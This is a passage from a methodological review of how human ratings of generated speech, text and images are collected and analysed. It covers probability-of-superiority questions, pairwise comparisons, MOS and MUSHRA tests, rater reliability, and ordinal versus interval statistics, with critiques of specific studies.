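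Raters answered the SPA questions after reading five stories by each writer, but rated only the first story by each, and a single story is a much noisier guide to a writer. The SPA questions were also about the writers, while the ratings were of individual stories. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference in results came from the five-point scale. A fairer test would have averaged ratings of all 25 stories.

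Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject low statistical power as an explanation because they calculate that, given the observed effects, every test had a power of nearly 100% at the 0.001 significance level. That can't be right for the non-significant differences. If an observed effect falls exactly on the threshold for significance, its calculated power is about 50%, because a repeat of the experiment would land on either side about equally often. The differences between curie and babbage and between davinci and curie missed even the 0.1 threshold, so their power at the far stricter 0.001 level must be well below 50%.

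The wording may have helped SPA. Each question about model size named the larger model first, asking for the chance that babbage is better than ada, that curie is better than babbage, or that davinci is better than curie. A rater who tends to answer above 50% would push all three results in the expected direction. Of the comparisons with an expected winner, only ada against the human named the expected loser first, and the preference for the human looks too small. Raters gave babbage a 69% chance of being better than ada and rated each larger model above the last, but gave the human only a 58% chance of being better than ada.

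The expected order is also partly an assumption. Larger models plausibly wrote better stories. But the researchers expected no difference between the human and davinci stories because people in a 2021 study could not tell such texts apart, and people may prefer one text even when they can't tell which one a human wrote. The researchers had also shortened the human stories to at most the length of the longest machine story, which may have cut off some endings. Davinci's stories may really have been better in this test.

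A second experiment used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. One system received prompts such as "ball on a chair" unchanged, and the other received the same words in scrambled order. Sixty raters compared sets of one, two, four or eight images from each and estimated the probability in both directions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky excluded anyone whose two answers totaled more than 110% for any comparison, along with a few others, which left 29 people. These raters significantly preferred the images from unscrambled prompts, whichever system the question named first.

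Raters also became more certain as they saw more images, except that those who had seen only one from each system were surprisingly confident. They may not have imagined how much a system's output could vary. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend at least four examples. The test included no category ratings, so it can't show that SPA works better than category ratings do. It does confirm the concern about wording, because the excluded raters were reluctant to give a system less than a 50% chance. The researchers had not applied this filter in the story experiment.

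SPA still averages numbers that people may use differently. If 60 raters give X a 45% chance and 40 raters give it 95%, the average is 65% and X wins, although most raters lean slightly towards Y. The method assumes these percentages are unbiased estimates, a strong assumption about people's grasp of probability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that SPA doesn't measure how large a preference is.

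### The same raters using both methods

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting first rated works from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same works on the same qualities. The 150 paintings were in three categories, and five specialists judged each category.

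| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 3,750 | 45,900 |
| Hours of expert time | about 7 | about 108 |
| Agreement between experts' rankings (Kendall's W, maximum 1) | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Agreement on individual pairs (Fleiss' kappa, maximum 1) | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| One expert's correlation with the five-expert ranking | 0.791 | 0.860 |
| Three experts' correlation with the five-expert ranking | 0.910 | 0.947 |

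Rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons, partly because comparisons supplied more data. A painting's place in one expert's ranking was based on a single rating in the first method and about 24 comparisons in the second. The row on individual pairs is a fairer test because the researchers converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties for the same pairs. Comparisons still produced more agreement in that row, but by a smaller absolute margin.

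Three experts needed about 1.4 hours in total to rate a category, and their combined ranking correlated at 0.910 with that of all five experts. One expert needed about 7.2 hours to make the comparisons and reached 0.860. These correlations aren't strictly comparable, because each method has its own five-expert ranking and three experts make up more of that panel than one does. Still, an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to hire more people to rate than to ask a few people for thousands of comparisons.

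The experts used the rating scale differently, which is a reason to ask for comparisons instead. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues recommend using comparisons to order the paintings, and using the paintings whose ratings agreed closely to set the level of the scores. They treat the average ratings of those paintings as points on a 1–5 scale, so the final scores still depend on the assumption that the scale's steps are equal.

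In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed with each other more and worked faster when they compared image captions than when they scored them. The total time depends on how many comparisons each item gets.

Song and colleagues had professional translators evaluate ten pairs of translation systems. In the standard procedure, a translator sees one translation at a time and marks each error and its severity. In the simplest alternative, the translator sees two translations and says which is better. The same three people judged each translation both ways. Choosing the better translation raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, maximum 1) only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Marking errors with both translations in view raised it more, to 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to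 German.

The two methods picked the same winner in nine of the ten pairs, and the difference in the tenth pair was not significant under direct comparison. Song and colleagues estimate that simple comparison costs about a third less than error marking. The result doesn't show how comparisons perform against a MOS, because their baseline was not a five-category rating.

Showing raters two outputs together can change their judgments even if the scale stays the same. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people rated language-model responses from 1 to 7, both in pairs and one at a time. The rankings implied by the two sets of ratings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties probably account for some of this, but the researchers also suspect that people attend to different qualities when they see both responses.

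### Unreliable raters and near ties

Asking raters to choose between two responses doesn't make them consistent. When raters repeated 75 comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they preferred the same response both times in only 68% of them. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, but we would expect it if near ties are hard to judge.

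Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a reliability $q$ for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that a rater judges properly with probability $q$ and otherwise flips a coin:

$$P(\text{rater picks } i \text{ over } j) = q\,\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

If careful raters would choose $i$ 75% of the time, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 chooses it 70% of the time. The model estimates each rater's reliability from how well their choices fit the emerging ranking, and gives less weight to less reliable raters.

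The researchers tested it on comparisons of 28 image compression systems. They resampled the raters thousands of times and checked how often each model ranked the official winner first. They had screened one group of raters for eyesight and display quality, but not the other.

| Model | Screened raters | Unscreened raters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry without rater reliability | 98.9% | 23.6% |
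| Earlier model with rater reliability | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Aczel and colleagues' model | 99.9% | 61.4% |

The new model helps a lot with unscreened raters, but screening helps more. With screened raters, even the model that ignores reliability identified the winner almost every time. The new model's benefit is also mostly limited to identifying first place, since all three models' full rankings agreed with the official one about equally well. The paper discloses that two of the researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of analysis and funded the data collection.

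The model can also fail to distinguish unusual taste from carelessness. A listener who consistently prefers a lower-pitched voice may disagree with the majority as often as someone who clicks at random, and the model will give both less weight. This makes sense when a question has a right answer, but it's harder to defend when the purpose is to learn what a varied group of people likes.

Raters may also favour an output because of its position. The leaderboard in *DSArena* (2026), which ranks language models on data analysis, adds a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for this.

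Even tens of thousands of votes may not separate the leaders. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) examined 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and found that removing two of them changed which version of GPT-4 came first. The two versions were practically tied, so it was a mistake to name a single winner. The same caution applies to a MOS lead of 0.05.

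### Continuous scales

Machine translation researchers have tried most of these methods in turn. In 2006, judges at WMT, the field's main annual competition, rated fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount that in 2007 raters took longer and agreed less when they gave such ratings than when they ranked translations, and the competition moved to ranking. It tried a continuous scale from 0 to 100 in 2016 and made it the standard a year later. The new scores ordered the systems much as the rankings had and also gave an absolute level of quality.

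Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales over categories and say WMT's procedure follows much of their advice. But Song and colleagues report that as translation systems improved, its 0–100 scores wrongly ranked high-quality human translations below machine output. A finer scale doesn't help raters who miss errors. In 2021, WMT introduced error marking by experts who could see the surrounding text.

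A slider solves the rounding problem, because 3.1 and 3.9 no longer receive the same score. But a move from 50 to 60 may still not represent the same improvement as a move from 80 to 90. Suppose one system's two outputs score 90 and 50, and another's both score 68. The first system leads on average, 70 to 68. If each point above 80 represents half as much quality as a point below 80, the 90 should count as 85, and the first system trails, 67.5 to 68.

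The 0-to-100 scale therefore hides the spacing problem more than it solves it, because its markings make the scores look evenly spaced. Numbers may distort ratings less than words do, since Kaiser and Lepinteur's respondents spaced the numbers from 0 to 10 fairly evenly. But Zieliński's listeners used a 100-point scale, and the score for the same recording moved by 27 points when the other recordings changed.

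Adding positions to a rating scale doesn't guarantee more precise answers either. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a 0–5 scale with wider ones, including 0–100, and found that within each gender, raters agreed with one another most on the 0–5 scale.

Slider scores do allow a finer check for dominance, which compares the two systems' shares of scores above each point on the slider instead of above only four cuts.

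## Ratings of generated speech

Developers of text-to-speech systems usually ask listeners to rate how natural each sentence sounds and average the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). In *Position*, a paper on the responsible evaluation of synthetic speech, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe MOS as the dominant protocol for human judgments. Recent studies often add a similarity MOS, which measures how closely a cloned voice resembles the original speaker, and a comparative MOS, which measures how much better one sample is than another.

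Equal steps between categories are especially hard to defend for similarity ratings. The 2023 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition, used a scale with five categories: "completely different person", "probably a different person", "similar", "probably the same person" and "exactly the same person" (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023*, 2023). Four of these labels are about identity, but the middle one is about resemblance. A listener who hears a good impersonator could truthfully choose either "similar" or "completely different person", so even the order of the categories is in doubt.

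Researchers also use the averages to train models that predict the MOS of a recording, and developers use the predictions in place of a listening test. These models inherit the assumption that the codes are equally spaced, along with any peculiarities of the original listeners. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) ask developers to call such scores "predicted MOS" because no listener gave them.

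### Different tests under one name

Papers often leave out details needed to interpret a MOS. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, checked 80 papers from Interspeech 2022. Of these, 62 did not name the platform used to recruit listeners, 68 did not explain how they screened listeners or handled invalid answers, and 51 did not give the listeners' instructions. Nine papers let listeners answer in half-point steps.

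*MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) describes a rating scale at Google with half-point steps, which gives listeners nine categories instead of the usual five. Only the whole numbers have labels. A listener who can't decide between "good" and "excellent" can choose 4.5, but would have to pick one on the usual scale. Averages from the two scales therefore aren't interchangeable, even though both run from 1 to 5.

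The order of the labels can vary too. In the standard telephone scale, "bad" is 1 and "poor" is 2. Camp and colleagues list the labels from the bottom as "poor, bad, fair, good, and excellent", and one of Chiang and colleagues' own tests uses the same order. Either case may be an error in the write-up. If listeners did see the labels in that order, anyone who chose by label instead of number would have given the worst samples a 2 instead of a 1.

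Chiang and colleagues repeated a listening test more than ten times with the same recordings to find out how much undisclosed details matter. The recordings covered 50 sentences, each spoken by a human and by three well-known systems, FastSpeech 2, Tacotron 2 and VITS. Nine people rated each recording in each test, giving 450 ratings per system. The listeners came from two crowdsourcing platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and from the researchers' university.

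| Listeners and question | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, good approval record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Mechanical Turk, passed a listening check | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Mechanical Turk, UK only | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| Prolific, US, naturalness | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Prolific, US native speakers, naturalness | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
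| Same, naturalness with bare labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Same, distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Same, naturalness with a list of things to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

The listening check had a large effect. Chiang and colleagues asked 90 workers with good approval records to pick the more natural recording in ten pairs, each with one human and one synthetic voice. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice. The researchers then repeated the MOS test with the 29 workers who had chosen the human voice in more than 70% of pairs. The gap between the best and worst averages grew from 0.13 to 0.99, and Tacotron 2 moved ahead of FastSpeech 2. Selecting people who preferred human voices was bound to raise the human score relative to the others, but it didn't obviously favour one synthetic system over another.

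The effect of the instructions is less certain. VITS came first when the question was about distortion and last when listeners had a list of things to consider, but each version of the question went to a different group of only nine people. Two tests in the table show how much the choice of listeners might matter. Both asked Prolific users in the United States the same question about naturalness, and the only stated difference is that one required English as a first language. VITS beat Tacotron 2 in one and lost to it in the other.

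The reversals are also lopsided. VITS leads Tacotron 2 by as much as 0.78 but never trails it by more than 0.15, which is barely significant even if all 450 ratings are independent. FastSpeech 2 never leads Tacotron 2 by more than 0.09. The experiments give good reason to report who the listeners were and what they were asked, but they are weaker evidence that a change of wording reverses a clear difference between systems.

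### Saturation near the top of the scale

Many synthetic voices now score close to human recordings. Yang and colleagues write that the mean opinion score (MOS) then tends to saturate, which hides differences between the best systems. The same gain in underlying quality also raises the average less near the top of the scale.

Saturation distorts statements about how close a system is to human speech. With the thresholds from the compression example (−1.5, −0.5, 0.2 and 1.5), an old system with a latent quality of 0.5 would have an expected MOS of 3.60, and a human recording with a latent quality of 2.0 would have 4.65. A new system halfway between them, at 1.25, would have 4.21, so it would close half of the latent gap but 58% of the MOS gap. Neither figure is the true one, since the latent scale also depends on an assumed distribution. Perrotin and colleagues advise against ever saying that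 a system "closes half the gap to natural speech", because the ratings are ordinal.

A system can tie with human speech without having reached the ceiling. Among Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records, VITS and the human recordings both averaged 3.74, well below "excellent", but the workers who passed the listening check rated the human recordings 0.20 higher. The tie probably came from workers who weren't listening carefully or couldn't hear the difference. Reporting the share of ratings in each category would help readers distinguish such a tie from a real ceiling, where most ratings of both the system and the human speech are in the top category.

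Ordinal regression can account for compression at the top of the rating scale when systems still differ in their shares of "excellent" ratings. If listeners give nearly every sample the top rating, the data contain too little information to tell the systems apart, and researchers need a different test.

### Adding a reference and an anchor

In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) tried to make high-quality systems easier to tell apart. A standard MUSHRA test, in which listeners rate several versions of a recording side by side, becomes tiring with more than a few systems. MUSHRA-1S shows one system at a time, with a clean reference and a deliberately degraded anchor that stay the same throughout the test. They compared it with standard MUSHRA and with five-category ratings, using crowdworkers and 100 speech files.

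The study used two MUSHRA tests and a category rating test to evaluate speech codecs, which compress a voice for transmission and reconstruct it at the other end. All three tests gave the same ranking for three versions of one codec that were easy to tell apart. With four closer codecs, A to D, every test showed significant differences in four of the six pairs, and none showed one between B and C. The difference between C and D was significant in both MUSHRA tests but not in the category ratings.

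In a further experiment with four high-quality codecs and a fairly good anchor, category ratings could not separate any codec from its neighbours in the ranking. Too few ratings per file is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers collected eight category ratings per file and set a minimum of only six for the MUSHRA tests. They analysed the category ratings with t tests and did not try an ordinal model, which might have recovered some of the difference.

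Lechler and Balić also report that MUSHRA-1S scores agreed with standard MUSHRA scores better than category ratings did. This is weaker evidence, because they treated standard MUSHRA scores as correct, and MUSHRA-1S uses the same slider, reference and anchor. They also matched the category averages to the 0–100 scores by adjusting the limits of the two chart axes, which is a linear conversion. If the categories are unevenly spaced, averages converted this way will disagree with slider scores even when both tests rank the codecs the same way.

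The choice of anchor also affected the ranking. In a MUSHRA-1S test with a low-quality anchor, listeners rated a codec called Stablecodec below another called ESC, and a repeat of the test gave the same result. With a better anchor, Stablecodec scored higher than ESC. The researchers suspect that the particular faults of the low-quality anchor influenced listeners, but they couldn't explain why Stablecodec also scored lower in category ratings, which presented no anchor. Treating the scores as ordinal would not solve this problem, because the listeners' ranking itself changed.

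A reference recording suits tests of codecs better than tests of text-to-speech. A codec is supposed to reproduce the original recording, so any audible change is a fault. A text-to-speech system can read a sentence well but differently from the reference speaker, and listeners may mark it down for the difference. Cooper and colleagues add that no true MUSHRA test exists for text-to-speech because there are no agreed anchors, so the scores remain relative to the other systems in the test.

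### Comparative MOS

In a comparative test, a listener hears two versions of a sentence and says which is better and by how much. Google's scale, as Camp and colleagues describe it, runs from −3 to +3. Zero means "about the same", and the three steps on either side are "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The researcher averages the scores, and a positive average favours the new system.

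Averaging brings the spacing question back. Suppose 70 of 100 listeners find a new voice slightly better and the other 30 find the old voice better. The average is

$$0.70\times1 - 0.30\times2 = +0.10$$

The new voice wins if "better" stands for a difference twice as large as "slightly better". If the difference is 2.5 times as large, the average is −0.05 and the old voice wins.

This scale does have one advantage over the codes 1 to 5. "About the same" is a natural zero, and it is reasonable to give "slightly better" the same value whichever voice it favours. With that symmetry, and writing $h_k$ for the size of the step from strength $k-1$ to strength $k$, the average is

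$$\text{comparative MOS} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} h_k\,[P(Y \ge k) - P(Y \le -k)]$$

Each bracket is the share of listeners who preferred the new voice by at least a given strength, minus the share who preferred the old one by at least as much. If no bracket is negative and at least one is positive, the new voice wins whatever the size of the steps. In the example, the brackets are +0.40, −0.30 and 0, so the result depends on the size of the steps. Readers can check this if a paper publishes the share of listeners who chose each of the seven ratings.

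Comparative scores appear more repeatable than differences between separate MOS tests. Camp and colleagues reran tests from a year of Google's evaluations, using 40 pairs of systems that had both a comparative test and two separate MOS tests. The correlation between original and repeat results was 0.975 for comparative scores and 0.835 for differences between MOS scores. Each MOS test covered only one system, so the two scores being compared could come from different groups of listeners. The study therefore doesn't show how a comparative test performs against a MOS test in which the same people rate both systems.

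The reruns also showed that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow. If the standard errors had been right, repeated MOS scores would have differed from the originals by 0.024 on average. They differed by 0.068, 2.83 times as much. The standard errors for comparative scores were too small by a factor of 1.67.

This happened largely because listeners each rated many samples, and the standard formula treats their ratings as independent. Camp and colleagues corrected for this with a cluster bootstrap. They drew listeners at random with replacement, keeping all of each listener's ratings, until they had a sample of the original size. They computed its average, repeated this 10,000 times, and used the spread of those averages as the new standard error. This standard error implied a typical difference of 0.069 between repeated MOS tests, almost exactly what they observed.

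A factor of 2.83 in the standard error means that about 970 ratings, the typical number in these tests, carried as much information as 120 independent ones. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only about half the time. The error should be smaller when every listener rates every system, but small panels are common. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015) found in *Are we using enough listeners?* that, of the papers at a 2014 conference that evaluated synthetic speech, more than 60% used fewer than 20 listeners. In data from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, the significance of differences in naturalness became stable only with more than 30 listeners.

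### Analyses that use only the order of ratings

Speech researchers disagree about whether to average ratings. Cooper and colleagues tell reviewers that MOS data are ordinal, so non-parametric tests such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank and Mann-Whitney tests are appropriate. Of these two, only the Mann-Whitney test does not rely on the spacing between scale points. However, in its usual form it treats all ratings as independent, and Camp and colleagues' results suggest that this could be a larger error than relying on the spacing.

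Camp and colleagues defend treating the ratings as an interval scale. They argue that statisticians dispute the case against it, that parametric methods tolerate violated assumptions fairly well, and that an ordinal interpretation would rule out the confidence intervals that the ITU recommends. The last argument is about convenience, and it isn't quite right, because a researcher can put a confidence interval around a top-two share or a probability of superiority using the same cluster bootstrap.

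Rosenberg and Ramabhadran (2017) had already connected the two problems in *Bias and Statistical Significance in Evaluating Speech Synthesis with Mean Opinion Scores*. In 46 past listening tests, the most generous and the strictest rater in a test differed by more than two points on average. This gap overstates the typical difference between raters, but it is large enough to matter whenever different people rate different systems. They recommend non-parametric tests and caution against using any test without adjusting for rater bias. Ranking everyone's ratings together would not remove the bias, because a generous listener's "good" would still outrank a strict listener's "fair".

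The Blizzard Challenge is the clearest example of a large speech evaluation that switched to ordinal regression. Earlier organisers had compared every pair of systems with a signed-rank test and applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. The main quality test in 2023 had 21 entries, including a human voice and two baseline systems, making 210 pairs. Perrotin and colleagues thought the correction made real differences too hard to detect. They also objected that five categories produce many ties, which weakens a rank test.

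They instead compared the systems using an ordinal regression with random effects for listeners and sentences. They showed the share of each rating in stacked bars and called the means "not meaningful", but still ordered the systems in the charts by mean. If two systems' distributions cross, their order can depend on the spacing assumed between ratings, although readers can check the bars for a crossing.

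The regression showed that speech experts rated differently from other listeners in every quality and similarity test. In the main quality test, there was also a significant interaction: the size of the differences between systems depended on whether the listener was a native French speaker. The systems' order may have been the same for both groups, although Perrotin and colleagues describe the result as an effect on relative order. That test had only 25 non-native speakers, compared with 336 native speakers.

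The organisers dealt with saturation in two stages. They used the results of the first to group systems that the regression had trouble separating, then sent the top group to a MUSHRA test. Listeners in the first stage began by hearing one sentence from ten different systems, to encourage them to use the whole scale. This probably made the scores less comparable with those from other tests, because the tendency to use the whole scale is behind the range-equalizing bias that Cooper and Yamagishi studied.

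The switch doesn't seem to have been necessary. Cooper and colleagues, citing a later analysis of the 2023 challenge, say that well-chosen non-parametric tests between pairs of systems are sufficient, although a Bonferroni correction can still hide real differences. That analysis addresses which systems differ significantly, but it doesn't show whether ranking them by average rating would have misled anyone.

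*Subjective Evaluation of Text-to-Speech Models* compared category ratings with ranking by elimination, which orders several systems without testing every pair separately. The two methods gave statistically similar results, even for systems that sounded nearly alike. This gives some support for ordering systems by their average rating. The support is stronger than agreement between two rating tests would be, because ranking doesn't use the codes 1 to 5. However, a small experiment could still miss a real disagreement between the methods.

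### Ranking systems that are nearly tied

When researchers apply rank-based methods to average ratings instead of individual ratings, they lose the size of the differences between systems. Systems with averages of 3.96 and 3.95 get different ranks, just as systems with averages of 4.5 and 2.5 do. *Transformation of Mean Opinion Scores* (Naderi and Möller, 2020) points out that two averages differ by 0.01 if 99 of 100 listeners rate both systems the same and one listener rates them one category apart.

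Naderi and Möller examined 18 sets of laboratory speech ratings, with about 50 conditions each. When they ranked the conditions by mean opinion score (MOS), 86% of neighbouring pairs differed by less than the 95% confidence interval of at least one of the two. Much of the fine ordering could therefore be noise. This matters when a developer uses Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, to check whether an automatic predictor agrees with listeners. By Naderi and Möller's formula, missing a single tie can change the correlation by up to about 0.05 with ten conditions, but only about 0.002 with fifty.

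Their remedy is to treat two scores as tied when at least one lies inside the other's confidence interval. A system joins a group of tied systems only if it ties with every member. If it could join two groups, it joins the closer one. They tested this by adding random noise to the ten best scores in a dataset and correlating the noisy ranking with the original. In the worst of 1,000 runs at each noise level, the correlation was more stable with the ties than without them.

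The rule is less strict than a significance test. If two systems have equally wide intervals and independent ratings, the rule separates them as soon as their difference exceeds the margin of error of one score, which corresponds to a p-value of about .17. If the standard errors ignore repeated ratings by the same listener, the intervals will be too narrow and the rule will miss ties. Because the rule compares averages, the ties can also depend on the numeric codes assigned to the rating categories.

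The naturalness ratings that Chiang and colleagues collected from US native speakers show how the rule works. FastSpeech 2 scored 3.06, VITS scored 3.14 and Tacotron 2 scored 3.23, with margins of error of about 0.1. VITS could tie with either of the other two, but FastSpeech 2 and Tacotron 2 are too far apart to tie with each other. The rule groups VITS with FastSpeech 2, which is 0.08 away, instead of Tacotron 2, which is 0.09 away, and leaves Tacotron 2 alone in first place.

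## Ratings of generated text

Researchers who ask people to rate generated text usually average the answers, as speech researchers do. A few have also published an ordinal analysis of the same ratings, and their main conclusions held up. However, some of these analyses still depend on the numeric codes assigned to the answers, and researchers may be more willing to publish an analysis that supports their conclusions.

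### How researchers analyse text ratings

Of the 135 papers that Amidei and colleagues reviewed in 2019, 37 used Likert scales, and 31 of those treated the answers as interval data. Only one of the 31 gave a reason. Another 48 papers used other rating scales. Of these, 37 treated the answers as interval data and two explained why. Just one paper combined several items into a single score, as Likert intended.

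The classification is rough, because Amidei and colleagues sorted papers by whether their statistics were parametric, and some non-parametric tests also rely on equal steps. This probably didn't change the totals much, since the most common non-parametric tests, chi-squared and Mann-Whitney, don't rely on equal steps. Amidei and colleagues also noted a lack of studies on how much the choice of method matters for generated text. Howcroft and Rieser later began to fill this gap with simulations.

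It is hard to tell whether practice has changed since then, because later counts measure different things. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024), which covers programs that turn data into sentences, lists five papers that used analysis of variance and four that used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The split is nearly even, but nine papers are too few to show a trend. In the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction, most of the tests in Syiem and Velloso's sample from 2024 still assumed equal steps between ratings.

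Many papers on text generation include no significance test. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of preprints using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024, while the share combining human and automatic evaluation rose from 39.5% to 45.2%. *What Comes Next?* (2026), which tests how well models continue stories, averages four scores from each evaluation and has about five evaluations per system in each medium. With so few evaluations, sampling error is probably a bigger problem than uneven spacing between scale points.

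Some researchers acknowledge that ratings are ordinal but average them before running an ordinal test, which assumes equal distances between ratings. *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (2026) used rank tests because the ratings were ordinal, but first averaged each participant's ratings of eight explanations. Suppose a participant gives one method four 5s and four 2s, and another method four 4s and four 3s. Both average 3.5, so they count as a tie in the rank test. If the step from 4 to 5 were twice as large as the others, the first method would have the higher average.

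*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) subtracted ratings of human answers from ratings of language models' answers and fitted an ordinal regression to the differences. The regression uses only the order of the differences, but that order depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. A rise from 1 to 3 counts as larger than a rise from 4 to 5, which an ordinal scale can't establish. Fitting the regression to the original ratings, with a term for who wrote each answer, would have avoided this problem.

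### Comments on scientific papers

In *RBTACT*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write useful peer-review comments. They first trained it to imitate reviewers' comments, then used authors' replies to teach it to prefer comments that had led to revisions. To evaluate it, they had nine systems each write one comment on each of 50 papers. Three experienced reviewers rated every comment from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent") on five qualities, including actionability (whether the comment gives authors clear next steps).

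For two of the qualities, Wu and colleagues also reported ordinal summaries. These are the results for actionability:

| System | Mean | Median | Rated 4 or 5 | Average ridit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbtAct | 3.46 | 4 | 52% | 0.548 |
| GPT-5-chat | 3.38 | 3 | 47% | 0.523 |
| RbtAct, first training stage only | 3.28 | 3 | 45% | 0.497 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 3.27 | 3 | 44% | 0.494 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.22 | 3 | 42% | 0.478 |
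| MARG | 3.20 | 3 | 41% | 0.474 |
| LimGen | 3.16 | 3 | 40% | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.15 | 3 | 39% | 0.461 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 3.06 | 3 | 35% | 0.437 |

The means, the shares of high ratings and the ridits all give the same order. The medians exaggerate RbtAct's lead because 52% is just above half and 47% is just below. For helpfulness, the ridits and the means again give the same order, with GPT-5-chat first. The share of high ratings moves MARG above DeepReviewer, but their means were almost equal.

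Wu and colleagues conclude that their main findings don't depend on treating the ratings as interval data. That seems right for the ranking, although we can't check whether any cumulative curves cross without the share of ratings in every category. The conclusion is less convincing for the significance tests. RbtAct was significantly more actionable than six of the eight other systems, but not GPT-5-chat (p = .276) or DeepReviewer (p = .086). These were Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use distances between codes, although Wu and colleagues say they avoid assuming interval data.

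The tests also seem to have counted each reviewer's rating as a separate observation. With one pair of scores for each of 50 papers, the signed-rank statistic can't exceed 1,275 (the sum of the ranks from 1 to 50), but the published values run from 1,538 to 2,186.5. Three reviewers' ratings of the same comment aren't independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

Wu and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of comparisons either. If we apply Holm's correction to the eight actionability tests, only the leads over Qwen, DeepSeek and LimGen remain significant. The lead over the version with only the first training stage (p = .018), which tests whether learning from authors' replies helped, is no longer significant. Assuming that the rating points are equally spaced is therefore one of the smaller problems with these results.

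The ordinal summaries also contain inconsistent figures. The interquartile range of RbtAct's helpfulness ratings is given as 2 to 5, but 82% of those ratings were 4 or 5, so its lower end can't be below 4. The actionability ridits average 0.486, but ridits based on pooled ratings must average 0.5 when each system has the same number of ratings. These errors may not affect the ranking, but publishing the counts in each category would let readers correct them.

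### Names for concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that links its output to about 33,000 named concepts. A different language model wrote the names, and the researchers wanted to know whether people found them as apt as human-written names.

In the first stage, nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in text about each of 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list they saw and rated its coherence. In the second stage, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well candidate names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. The candidates usually included one name written by the language model, two written by people and two belonging to similar concepts. The raters didn't know who had written each name, and nobody rated their own.

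This produced 1,025 ratings, including 205 of the language model's names and 402 of people's names. Madsen and colleagues compared those two groups in several ways:

| Analysis | Model's names compared with people's | Relies on equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.98 against 3.50 | Yes |
| Linear mixed-effects model | +0.47 points (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65) | Yes |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 79% against 63% | No |
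| Chance of outscoring a person's name | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | No |
| Bayesian ordinal regression | Odds ratio 2.38 (1.23 to 4.01) | No |

All five favour the language model's names, and the effect sizes are consistent. The odds of a 4 or 5 are 0.79/0.21 = 3.8 for the model's names and 0.63/0.37 = 1.7 for people's, a ratio of 2.2. A crossing also looks unlikely. The difference between the averages, 0.48, is the sum of the differences at the four cuts through the scale. The cut between 3 and 4 contributes 0.16, so the other three average about 0.11.

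The analyses differ much more in the uncertainty of their estimates. The linear estimate is about five standard errors from zero, while the ordinal estimate, on the log-odds scale, is about three. The main reason is probably the random effects in the ordinal regression, which cover the rater, the concept, the occasion and the individual name, rather than how each model treats the categories. The linear model's interval is almost exactly what we would get by treating all 607 ratings as independent. But those ratings cover only 34 names by the language model and about twice as many by people, and a name that one rater finds apt will probably appeal to others as well.

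The language model's lead was 0.22 points for the least coherent word lists and over 0.5 for the others, which Madsen and colleagues also take as evidence that it was naming real patterns. This claim depends more heavily on the spacing between ratings, because names for less coherent lists received lower ratings and the leads therefore come from different parts of the scale. If steps near the bottom represent larger differences in quality, the leads could be more similar than they look. The ordinal regression had no term for coherence, so it didn't test this claim.

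### Which checks get published

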